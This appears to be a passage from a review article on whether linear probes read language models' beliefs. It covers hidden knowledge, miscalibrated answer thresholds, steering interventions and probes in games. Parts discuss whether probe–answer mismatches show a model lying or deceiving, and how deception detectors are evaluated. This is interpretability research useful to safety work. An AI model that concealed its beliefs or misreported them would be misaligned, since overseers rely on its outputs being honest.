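The model's answers also contained information that the probe's output lacked. A weighted average of the two methods' probabilities beat the probe in four of the six comparisons, and for GPT-J on SciQ it raised accuracy from 88.6% to 90.5%. The probe also had the advantage of being trained on thousands of labelled answers. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct answers, its direct answers became more accurate than a probe of the original model on SciQ and CREAK, though not on BoolQ.

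### Right answers that a model never writes

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define hidden knowledge using a measure called K. For each question, they collect many possible answers and pair each right answer with each wrong one. K is the share of pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score, like an AUC within a single question, except that ties count as failures. A model has hidden knowledge if a score computed from its activations gives a clearly higher average K than any score computed from its output probabilities.

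The study tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers. For each question, it sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the right answer if the model hadn't produced it. It trained the probe mostly on questions the model answers correctly, so that the labels would match what the model knows.

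Here are Gemma's scores for the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. "B58" is also the name of a BMW engine.

| Answer | Right? | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" when asked if it is correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
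| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe had a higher average K than every output score for all three models and all four kinds of question. Its K was on average 40% higher than that of the best output score, the probability of "True", with the gap ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For about a sixth of those, or 9% of all questions, the probe still ranked the right answer above every wrong one.

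Gekhman and colleagues call a K of 1 perfect knowledge, but K measures only how well the probe ranks the answers. If we read the probe's numbers as credences, "Volvo" is almost certainly false and "Volvo Buses" is slightly more likely false than true. Both answers count as names for the same company here, so they should have about the same credence. The ranking shows that Gemma's activations contain information favouring the right answer, but it doesn't show that Gemma believes that answer.

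### A model that always answers YES

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) ask how much of this gap requires access to activations. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. They used 600 arguments, made by writing out 30 logical structures for 20 topics each. Each argument appeared once with a valid conclusion and once with an invalid one that differed by a single change of meaning, usually a switch between affirmative and negative.

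The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But a logistic probe on its activations ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964. For each of the 30 structures, Villuri and colleagues trained the probe on the other 29 and tested it on that one.

There is one more quantity between the activation and the answer. A model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. If it has to choose between YES and NO, its answer depends only on the margin between their logits:

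$$m = \mathrm{logit}(\text{YES}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{NO}) = u \cdot h$$

Here h is the final activation and u is the difference between the model's output weights for the two tokens. The margin m is therefore a linear score like a probe's, except that its weights are already in the model and need no extra training. The model answers YES whenever m is above 0.

The margin had an AUC of 0.887, so most of the information reached the model's output. But all 1,200 margins were positive, with an average 4.6 standard deviations above 0. If a hypothetical valid conclusion had a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one had 2.5, the margin would rank them correctly, but the model would answer YES to both because both margins are positive.

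Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold for the margin on 29 structures and applied it to the remaining one. The threshold was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. At that threshold, the model gives YES a probability of about 0.95, although the conclusion is roughly as likely to be invalid as valid. Using the median margin as the threshold worked equally well and requires no labels, only the knowledge that half the conclusions are valid.

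The model's YES seems to be a habit of answering rather than a belief that the conclusion follows. If the threshold were fine and the model believed every conclusion followed, only some more firmly than others, it should have answered NO when the researchers negated the question. It still mostly answered YES, and accuracy fell to 38%.

Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted threshold. They moved the average margin to within 0.01 standard deviations of 0 and raised accuracy to 81.4%. The order of the margins stayed largely the same (rank correlation 0.79). Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy further, to 90.2%, probably because the model worked out more of the logic before answering.

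### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Comparing the probe with the margin gives three possible diagnoses for a model whose answers are uninformative:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What could recover the right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | Moving the threshold |
| Concealed | Near 0.5 | High | Reading the activations |
| Absent | Low | Low | Neither of these |

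"Concealed" means the output weights don't pick up the information, and doesn't imply any intent to hide it. "Absent" means only that a linear probe finds nothing more than the margin does.

Qwen3-0.6B was mostly miscalibrated, with a little concealment, since the probe beat the margin by 0.076. This advantage almost disappeared in larger models:

| | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
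| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| Probe's advantage | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy, forced to choose YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| Accuracy, writing freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |

The drop to 84.8% at 8B happened because the model wrote neither YES nor NO in 113 of its 1,200 free responses. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports a similar failure of output. With the same model weights, turning on thinking mode lowered accuracy from 29.1% to 12.8%, while the AUC of an error probe changed by at most 0.004.

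In a second task, Qwen3-0.6B judged whether an ant following a list of moves on a grid would end up at a given position. With four to six moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which Villuri and colleagues diagnose as absence. With two or three moves, the margin had an AUC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704, a larger gap than in the logic task. Concealment may be more common when a model has only partly worked out an answer.

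The wording of the prompt also matters. Across 90 pairings of a prompt with one of five models, accuracy fell as the average margin moved away from 0 (rank correlation −0.93). But when Qwen3-4B had to answer "B" for a valid conclusion and "A" for an invalid one, its margin had an AUC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. The margin ranked almost every pair of valid and invalid conclusions the wrong way round, which changing the threshold cannot correct.

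### What the visible text reveals

A probe can also beat the model's answer by picking up surface cues in the text. Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the logic task and trained a probe on the candidate conclusion alone. It still reached an AUC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included, probably because many invalid conclusions sounded implausible. The clearest evidence that the model used the premises comes from conclusions that kept the same words but swapped two roles, where the probe's AUC was 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

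Villuri and colleagues ran another control on conclusions that the models wrote themselves, as in many earlier studies where a probe predicts whether a model's own text is correct. They built a rival classifier from ten visible features, such as the text's length and whether it was complete. For Qwen3-4B under strict grading, this classifier had an AUC of 0.947, while the probe on activations had 0.818. The models mostly failed by writing fragments or half-conclusions, so a reader could spot many errors without understanding the logic.

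Automatic grading made the problem harder to see. When the researchers graded conclusions by matching keywords, the probe scored 0.856 on new structures, which could be mistaken for evidence of an internal signal, but the visible features scored 0.870. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports a similar result for probes meant to locate the point where a model's reasoning fails. On new problems, those probes scored 0.463, while a rule that used only length scored 0.469.

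Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. Some of Liu and colleagues' mismatches look like threshold errors. Both of their models scored 61.8% on BoolQ, as they would if each gave the same answer to every question. On CREAK they scored 50–51%, and a model that confidently called every claim true would be counted as "deceiving" whenever the probe confidently recognised a false one. Liu and colleagues suspected that better prompts would change the CREAK results.

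Gekhman and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way. K compares answers to the same question, so adding a constant to every margin wouldn't change K. The probe also beat the probability of "True" in every test, and that score is close to the baseline Villuri and colleagues recommend. The output scores may contain a bias that varies from answer to answer, such as higher scores for famous names, which no single threshold would remove. Or the probe may have learned from its labels which kinds of answer tend to be right. A classifier trained on only the text of the questions and answers would help test this second explanation.

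### Inferring belief from behaviour

Another approach doesn't use activations. If having a belief means behaving as the belief predicts, as Dennett held, then we should look for a model's beliefs in its choices. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) test whether one number per case can predict how a model responds to many prompts.

The experiment covered nine models and 500 cases in each of three areas: patients who might have kidney disease, players who might be the werewolf in a game of hidden roles, and social science experiments in which one condition might outscore the other. Each model answered 16 prompts per case. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a verbal rating. The other thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

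Smolin and Wilder assume that a hidden number z between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 responses. For decision j,

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(a_j=1)}{1-\Pr(a_j=1)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

A higher z always makes the decision more likely, and α and β determine where the model switches. With α = 2 and β = 2, for example, the model is more likely than not to recommend screening when z exceeds 0.27. α and β are fitted on training cases. For a new case, z is inferred from some of the responses and used to predict the rest.

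For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out responses correctly about 80–95% of the time, by a measure that generalises AUC. They were much less accurate for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number or allowing a more flexible curve made no detectable difference. This is good evidence that the capable models' responses depend on something that works like a single degree of belief.

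They also checked how much of this a researcher could learn by asking for a probability. They compared predictions from the stated probability alone with predictions from all the other responses, counting only accuracy above the 50% expected by chance. If the resulting rankings were right 86% and 90% of the time, the stated probability would capture 0.36/0.40, or 90%, of the other responses' above-chance accuracy. It captured over 90% for the best models and considerably less for weak ones.

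This doesn't show that the stated number is at the right level. Smolin and Wilder set the scale of z so that a model's stated probabilities equal z on average, and their measure depends only on ranking. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that stated confidence can rise and fall with the confidence in a model's output probabilities and still be too high throughout. The probabilities stated by Sarfati and colleagues' forecaster were too high in this way.

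A model's decisions give some evidence about how high its credence is. Smolin and Wilder described the same choice in three ways: screen if the probability is at least 20%, accept a bet that wins 4 points or loses 1, or treat a missed case as 4 times as bad as a false alarm. Someone who maximises expected value would switch decisions at 20% in all three. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed thresholds, while Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off and switched at different points depending on the description. A weaker model might therefore state a probability of 0.6 and decline a bet that is favourable at 0.6. On Smolin and Wilder's account, it can still have a degree of belief but act on it at the wrong threshold.

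### When choices reveal more than the stated number

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, looked for cases where a model's stated probability can't be the belief behind its decision. They asked GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, for a diagnosis.

Suppose a model states a probability of 0.3 that each of 100 patients is ill, and 30 of them are. If that probability is the belief behind its diagnoses, the model should be as likely to diagnose illness in a healthy patient as in an ill one, because it has the same belief about both. If it instead diagnoses illness in 15 of the 30 ill patients and only 14 of the 70 healthy ones, its diagnoses contain information that the stated probability leaves out.

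All 16 combinations of model and medical task failed this test to some extent. Knowing who was ill improved predictions of the model's choices by up to 23%, though in several cases the improvement was negligible. These failures may be evidence, obtained without a probe, that models have information their stated probabilities leave out, but noise in the stated probabilities would also produce failures. When the researchers repeated a prompt, the stated probability typically varied by about 0.1, so a model could easily have different underlying credences for two patients to whom it gave the same stated probability. Smolin and Wilder's method allows for this noise by treating the stated probability as one imperfect measurement of z.

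Some of the variation in a model's stated probabilities is probably more than noise. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half the variation in the answers for a given case depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them, so the models seem to reach different views in different runs. A probe applied to a statement before any reasoning could therefore disagree with the final answer because the reasoning changed the model's view.

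### Four readings of a mismatch

A mismatch between a probe and an answer has at least four possible explanations:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Hidden belief: the model believes what the probe reads and says something else | The model's other choices fit the probe and not the answer |
| Faulty threshold: the output ranks statements correctly, but the cut-off is wrong | One constant repairs the answers, including on new subjects |
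| Unused information: the probe draws on something that plays no part in what the model does | The probe is more accurate but doesn't help predict the model's choices |
| No single belief: different prompts draw on different internal states | No single number predicts the model's responses |

The threshold is the easiest to check, because that requires only the output probabilities. But in the logic task, the corrected threshold carried over to new structures and only partly to new phrasings of the question, where accuracy was 63–83%, so researchers would need to set it again for each prompt.

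A hidden belief is much harder to establish. If a model lied consistently, its margin would rank falsehoods above truths and have an AUC near 0. Qwen3-4B's margin did this when the answers were "A" and "B", but it would be wrong to call that lying, since the model answered well when it could use words such as YES and NO. Changing the answer format is therefore a useful check. A researcher could also remove any reason the model might have to mislead and see whether its answer moves towards the probe's. The result would not be decisive, because, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out, changing the context easily changes a model's beliefs too, and models often take a described situation as an instruction to play a role.

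When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the model may have a correct belief that it failed to express, or its activations may contain information that it does not use. For example, on the 82 logic trials that Qwen3-4B got wrong, the probe was right 63.4% of the time. Both explanations are also possible for confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state nearly maximal confidence over 90% of the time, while probes distinguish their right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.6 to 0.8. It calls this a "readout failure", which assumes that the model has a better-informed confidence to read out. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* found that in Qwen-2.5-7B, the direction that predicts accuracy is at right angles to the one that predicts stated confidence.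 The stated confidence may therefore come from a separate process that does not use the information about accuracy. Interventions on activations can test this more directly.

The idea that a model has no single belief fits weak models best, since one number predicted their responses poorly. It also fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the probe and the answer each contained information the other lacked. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of honesty, counts a model as having a belief only if its answers to related questions are consistent, and larger models pass this check more often. But a model that answers consistently may not act consistently. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) found that agents' preferred actions often changed while the accuracy of their reported beliefs didn't.

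Smolin and Wilder's method could help distinguish a hidden belief from information the model doesn't use. Most of their nine models have open weights, so researchers could train a probe on the same cases, infer z from some of a model's responses, and check whether the probe's credence improves predictions of the model's other decisions. If it does, the probe captures something that influences the model's choices and wasn't fully revealed by the observed responses. If it doesn't, but the probe identifies ill patients better than z does, the probe is useful for diagnosis but a poor guide to what the model believes.

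## Does the model use the quantity that the probe reads?

The credence that a probe reads could help predict a model's choices without affecting them, because it might only be correlated with their cause. Researchers test for an effect by changing the activation and checking whether the model's behaviour also changes.

### How readable information can go unused

Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, x and y. Both average 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with a standard deviation around each average of 0.2 for x and 0.6 for y. The later layers use only y, and the model answers "True" whenever y is above 0.

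A logistic probe gives more weight to the less noisy number because that best separates true statements from false ones. Here, it gives x nine times as much weight as y. The probe classifies nearly every statement correctly, but it mostly reads x, which the model never uses.

An intervention can test whether the model uses the quantity that the probe reads. A researcher shifts the activation of the average false statement along the probe's weights until the probe scores it like the average true one. This takes a shift of about (2.20, 0.24). The model's answer depends only on y, which rises by 0.24, or 12% of the 2 needed. The same intervention with a mean-difference probe shifts the activation by (2, 2), which raises y by the full amount. Both probes classify more than 99.9% of statements correctly, so comparing their accuracy would not reveal this difference.

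But the mean-difference shift also moves x. In a real model, it moves every feature whose average differs between the true and false training statements. If the answer changes, at least one of those features affects it, but truth may not be among the ones that do.

### Changing the activation

To run the test, a researcher runs the model on a prompt, replaces the activation h at a chosen layer and token with h + αθ, and lets the later layers continue with the new activation. θ is the probe's direction, and α sets the size of the change.

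Adding αθ at the final token and layer changes the margin between two possible answers by αu·θ, where u is the difference between their output weights, so a shift there can change the answer directly. A shift over the statement can affect the answer only through the model's later processing.

Large shifts in the activations can also change answers just by disrupting the model, so researchers can compare shifts along the probe's direction with equally large shifts in random directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the probe's is typically about 1/64, so a random shift hardly changes the probe's reading. If random shifts change the answers as much as shifts along the probe's direction do, both effects probably come from the disruption.

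Shifting activations along the probe's direction can easily have more effect than shifting them along random directions, because most random directions have little to do with anything the model computes. A stricter test compares the probe's direction with one trained on another property, such as how probable the text is. Reversing the shift also helps, because the effect should reverse too if the model uses the direction, whereas damage to the model's computation might push the answer the same way both times.

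### Marks and Tegmark's interventions

Marks and Tegmark ran an early version of this test in 2023 on LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B. Their prompt gave two Spanish–English translations labelled "TRUE" or "FALSE", then a third for the model to label. They shifted activations at the end of the third statement, before the position where the model forms its answer. They scaled each shift so that adding it to the average activation for false statements gave the same probe output as the average activation for true statements.

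They measured the model's probability of "TRUE" minus its probability of "FALSE". If D⁺ and D⁻ are the averages of this difference for true and false statements, and D* is the average for false statements after the shift, the normalized indirect effect is

$$\mathrm{NIE} = \frac{D^* - D^-}{D^+ - D^-}$$

With invented values of 0.6 for true statements, −0.7 for false statements and 0.4 for false statements after the shift, the effect is 1.1/1.3 ≈ 0.85. An effect of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones. The same formula, with true and false statements swapped, applies to shifts from true to false.

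| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Cities | Mean-difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and their negations | Logistic | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and their negations | Mean-difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
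| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Mean-difference | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Probable and improbable text | Mean-difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

None of the probes were trained on translations, so a direction learned from cities or numbers affected the model's verdicts on a new subject. In the 13B model, the mean-difference directions had much larger effects than the logistic ones, although both kinds of probe classified translations about equally well. The two-number example shows how this can happen.

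Greater accuracy also did not always come with larger effects. Training the probes on "smaller than" statements as well as "larger than" statements made them more accurate on translations, but in the 13B model it lowered the mean-difference probe's effects from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53.

The last two rows show the comparison condition, which Marks and Tegmark used in place of random directions. They trained these probes on nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely. They call this direction a surprisingly good baseline, though weaker than the truth directions. It was clearly weaker for shifts from true to false in the 70B model (0.27 for the mean-difference probe, against at least 0.89 for every truth probe). For shifts from false to true, it scored 0.68, above the 0.58 for the direction trained on cities. The truth of a translation correlates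 with its probability at 0.95, so the model's verdicts could have depended partly on plausibility.

### What a changed verdict leaves out

The model in these experiments only had to write "TRUE" or "FALSE". Herrmann and Levinstein require a representation to play the role of a belief, which involves a good deal more. Suppose a researcher shifts the activation for "Surat is in Peru" towards "true" and then asks the model other questions:

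| Question | Expected answer if the model now believes the statement | Sign of something else |
|---|---|---|
| Is Surat in South America? | "Yes" becomes more likely | Only the verdict on the original sentence changes |
| What currency should a visitor to Surat bring? | Peruvian soles | Still Indian rupees |
| Is Oslo in Norway? | Still "yes" | The answer changes, so the shift affects unrelated claims |
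| Is it false that Surat is in Peru? | "No" becomes more likely | "Yes" becomes more likely, so the shift favours agreement |

The currency question is probably the best of these, because its answer shares no words with a verdict. But a failure there would be hard to interpret, because the model could still retrieve from its weights that Surat is in India after the researcher has altered its reading of one sentence. The earlier experiment that shifted premises in Llama-2-13B tested an inference, but it used a probe to read the conclusion, rather than the model's answers.

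A model may also use truth in a narrower role, to help predict later text. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains why next-token training might produce a truth direction. In the paper's training data, true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with false ones, so recognising whether an earlier statement is true helps predict what follows. The paper's one-layer model first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false along a direction, which improved its predictions. The paper also found support for the same pattern in pre-trained language models.

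Suppose half of all texts come from sources whose statements are true 95% of the time, and half from sources whose statements are true 30% of the time. A statement then has a 79% chance of being true if the one before it was true, but only 34% if it was false. A model that tracks truth can use this difference to predict the next statement.

In such a model, shifting a statement's representation towards "false" should make further falsehoods more likely, even on other subjects, which is a sensible inference about an unreliable source. But the model might not use the same representation when it gives advice or answers a question, so this effect alone would be weak evidence of belief.

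Friedman and Duede (2026) argue more generally in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods which match internal patterns to beliefs are too fragile and need grounding in behaviour. An intervention can supply some of that grounding if the researcher looks at enough of the model's behaviour.

### All four conditions in one study

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use together. They trained linear probes on whole-layer activations and on single attention heads. Each of a layer's many heads moves its own information between tokens, so shifting one head's output should disturb less of the model's other processing than shifting the whole layer.

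In the abstract, Mendozza and Søgaard report that accuracy was strong in large models and that steering along the probes' directions "reliably changes downstream behavior". Coherence was "moderate across models", and training on diverse data gave truth directions that stayed consistent across domains. The results were most encouraging for single heads. They conclude that language models can have beliefs according to some standard philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism.

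These claims are hard to weigh because the abstract includes no model names or figures. According to the abstract, coherence was measured with calibrated probes and by testing probes across datasets, but it doesn't specify which rules the credences broke or by how much. "Moderate" could mean small errors on most sentences or large errors on a few, and "downstream behavior" could mean anything from a changed verdict to changed recommendations. The abstract also describes the probes as "controlled", which in research on probes usually means comparing them with probes trained on arbitrary labels to check whether a probe is learning the task by itself. Steering needs a separate control, such as steering along random directions.

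### Beliefs and moves in strategic games

Games make it easier to say what a belief should do, because the player's goal is known and the best move depends on hidden facts. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, had Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen3-32B and gpt-oss-20B play three games:

- In matrix games, both players choose A or B at the same time, round after round. The hidden fact is usually how often the opponent plays each.
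- In a simplified poker game with 20 numbered cards, it is the opponent's card.
- In The Chameleon, all players but one know a secret word. The others try to identify the one who is bluffing, who tries to work out the word.

Sobotka and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the true values of the hidden facts from the activation at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move. They also asked the models to state their beliefs about the same facts. The probes were more accurate than the stated beliefs in four of five comparisons. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, for which the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe, so they compared the activation with the model's own vectors for the candidate words.

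They also had the models work out which of two types of opponent they faced. When the prompt stated how often each type played A, the probes for the larger models were right more than 75% of the time. When those frequencies also depended on whether a round was "red" or "blue", accuracy fell below 65%.

The probes had an advantage because they were trained on thousands of labelled games. But a linear predictor that saw only the raw game information stayed near chance at predicting the opponent's type, so the model must have combined that information in some useful way before the probe read it.

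The study also checked whether beliefs change coherently as evidence arrives. Let b_t(1) and b_t(2) be the credences after round t that the opponent is of type 1 or type 2, and let π₁(a) and π₂(a) be the probabilities that each type plays action a. Bayes' theorem requires that

$$\ln\frac{b_t(1)}{b_t(2)} - \ln\frac{b_{t-1}(1)}{b_{t-1}(2)} = \ln\frac{\pi_1(a_t)}{\pi_2(a_t)}$$

For example, suppose type 1 plays B with probability 0.72 and type 2 with probability 0.37. Seeing B should add ln(0.72/0.37) ≈ 0.67 to the log-odds of type 1, which raises a credence of 0.5 to 0.66.

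The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the observed changes and the required ones. A player who always made half the required change would have a perfect coefficient of 1, so the researchers also report the slope of the line relating the two, which would be 0.5 for that player.

In early rounds, the probed beliefs changed much more coherently than the stated ones, and for Llama in matrix games the slope was close to 1. The coefficient then fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 in matrix games and by turn 3 in the other two. The slope also fell below 1, so the probed beliefs changed less than the new evidence warranted. Some of this could come from the probe, because a probe that often misidentifies the opponent is unlikely to return extreme credences. Its credences would then change less in later rounds, even though the correct log-odds can keep growing.

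### From beliefs to moves

To test whether the model uses the quantity that the probe reads, Sobotka and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activation. They then compared the model's moves with its moves in games where the hidden fact had the target value. For example, a model might play A with probability 0.6, but with probability 0.2 when the hidden fact has the target value. If adding the weights lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.5, the model has moved only a quarter of the way to 0.2.

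In matrix games, the shifts brought the models closer in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. In poker, the result for gpt-oss-20B was about 50%. Results in The Chameleon were also at chance, but the researchers had no trained probe direction for that game. The probed beliefs about opponents in matrix games therefore seem to affect the models' moves somewhat, but not reliably.

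The researchers also worked out the best move given the probed belief. In about 95% of matrix games, this move would have earned more than the model's own play, which they scored by averaging over the model's probabilities for A and B. Under this scoring, a model that gives the worse move any probability earns less than the better move would, so the 95% mainly shows how often the probed belief points to the better move. The payoffs were also random, so in about half of such games one move is better whatever the opponent does, and playing well requires no belief about the opponent.

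Llama's play captured 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Acting on the probed belief would have captured 96.2% of the remaining improvement. It still did better than Llama's play when the researchers scored only the model's preferred move.

Part of the shortfall comes from the model's tendency to choose "A". The model often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the better move, but gave B a much lower probability when B was better. Swapping the labels showed that the preference followed the letter rather than the order of the options. Similarly, the small Qwen model answered YES to every logic question.

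Writing the probed belief into the prompt affected the models' moves more than the internal belief alone did, but didn't consistently raise their payoffs. The probe was least accurate when the models had to infer the opponent's type from payoffs, yet the larger models chose the best move more often there than in the easier versions of the task. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models chose these moves directly from the game's history and payoffs, without any representation of the opponent's type for the probe to read.

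They define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a linear probe can recover just before the move, and they don't assume that the model uses it. If a less accurate representation controls the moves, they count that as one way of failing to act on the belief. This definition makes sense for asking how much better the model could play. But for asking what the model believes, the representation that controls its moves is a better candidate for its belief, even if it is less accurate.

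### Would a credence of 0.6 act differently from 0.9?

Even a shift that changed every related answer could be altering a simple yes-or-no verdict. A degree of belief should also affect which risks are worth taking. Suppose a model can bet on a statement and wants to maximise its expected winnings:

| Bet | Break-even credence | At 0.6 | At 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win 1 or lose 1 | 0.5 | Accept | Accept |
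| Win 1 or lose 4 | 0.8 | Decline | Accept |
| Win 1 or lose 19 | 0.95 | Decline | Decline |

Only the bet with a break-even credence of 0.8 separates the two credences, so a test needs several stakes. It also needs shifts of the right size. For a linear probe with weights w and a current score of s, the smallest shift that sets the probe credence to p* is

$$h' = h + \frac{\ln\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} - s}{|w|^2}\,w$$

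With the weights w = (1.5, −0.5) from the first example of a probe, raising the probe's output for a statement from 0.5 to 0.6 requires shifting the activations by 0.16w. Raising it to 0.9 instead requires a shift of 0.88w. If the model uses the probed quantity as a credence, its choices should change at the stakes that match the new value.

Such a test could also help with calibration. Recalibrating a probe changes which shift in the activations counts as a shift to 0.6, and truth labels can't determine which scale the model uses. If the model bets sensibly, its choices could reveal the scale, because on the right one a shift to 0.6 would lead to the choices that are sensible at a credence of 0.6.

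No published experiment appears to have done this with a truth probe. Steering experiments more often push a representation towards an extreme. For example, *Confidence is Not Competence* (2025) switches a model's internal assessment of a task between unsolvable and solvable.

Intermediate values may also be harder to reach than the formula suggests. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) studies how a model represents the distribution behind a series of numbers. According to *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, a forum post about the work, the model is Llama-3.2-1B. As the researchers varied the distribution, the activations moved along curves. Whether credences in ordinary statements behave similarly is an open question, because the study covers only numbers. If they do, a straight shift halfway from "false" to "true" could end at a point that the model never normally produces.

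The experiment closest to a graded test concerns a model's confidence in its own answers. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They built a direction from 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials, all with correct answers, and added it to or subtracted it from the model's activations at four strengths. The model abstained less when they boosted its confidence and more when they suppressed it. Using a statistical analysis, they attributed most of the effect to changes in the model's confidence rather than in its rule for deciding whether to abstain.

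This is good evidence that something like confidence influences a choice, but it isn't quite a test of graded credence. Kumaran and colleagues chose their trials by the gap between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the direction may partly encode the tendency to abstain. A gradual change in the abstention rate wouldn't establish graded credence either, because shifting a yes-or-no verdict by different amounts could also produce gradual changes when averaged over many questions.

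Another part of the study also included GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen models. The researchers told the models to abstain when their confidence was below a given threshold, and varied that threshold. The models used their confidence to follow the instruction. Combining the two parts would come much closer to a graded test. If a shift raised Gemma's confidence from 0.6 to 0.9, the model should start answering when the threshold is 0.8, but its decisions at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.95 should not change.

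## Can a quantity pass without being the model's belief, or fail while being it?

A probe may produce coherent numbers without reading the model's beliefs, because coherence is a property of the numbers alone and several other things inside a model could produce it. A probe may also read the beliefs correctly and still produce incoherent numbers.

### Rival quantities

Levinstein and Herrmann list properties that a probe could pick up in place of truth, such as being true and socially acceptable to assert, or being believed by most Westerners. On settled facts these properties nearly coincide with truth, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show which one it tracks.

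They argue that coherence can't either. For any property, the probability that a sentence is true and has the property, plus the probability that it is false or lacks the property, must equal 1. This is correct, but a negation test instead compares the reading for A with the reading for not-A, and neither sentence need be both true and commonly believed. The table gives both readings for several rivals, with A true in every case.

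| What the probe reads | A is well known | A is obscure | Most people believe not-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| True and believed by most people | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| True or believed by most people | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Believed by most people | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| The average person's credence | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.2 and 0.8 |

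Every rival to the model's belief passes a negation test on well-known facts. Three of them fail when the test adds obscure truths and popular misconceptions, so it should include both. But the average person's credence passes on all of these statements. If each person's credences are coherent, their average is too, because it matches the credences you get by averaging the probabilities people give to each possible world. Real people are only roughly coherent, but a model could represent a more coherent version of public opinion.

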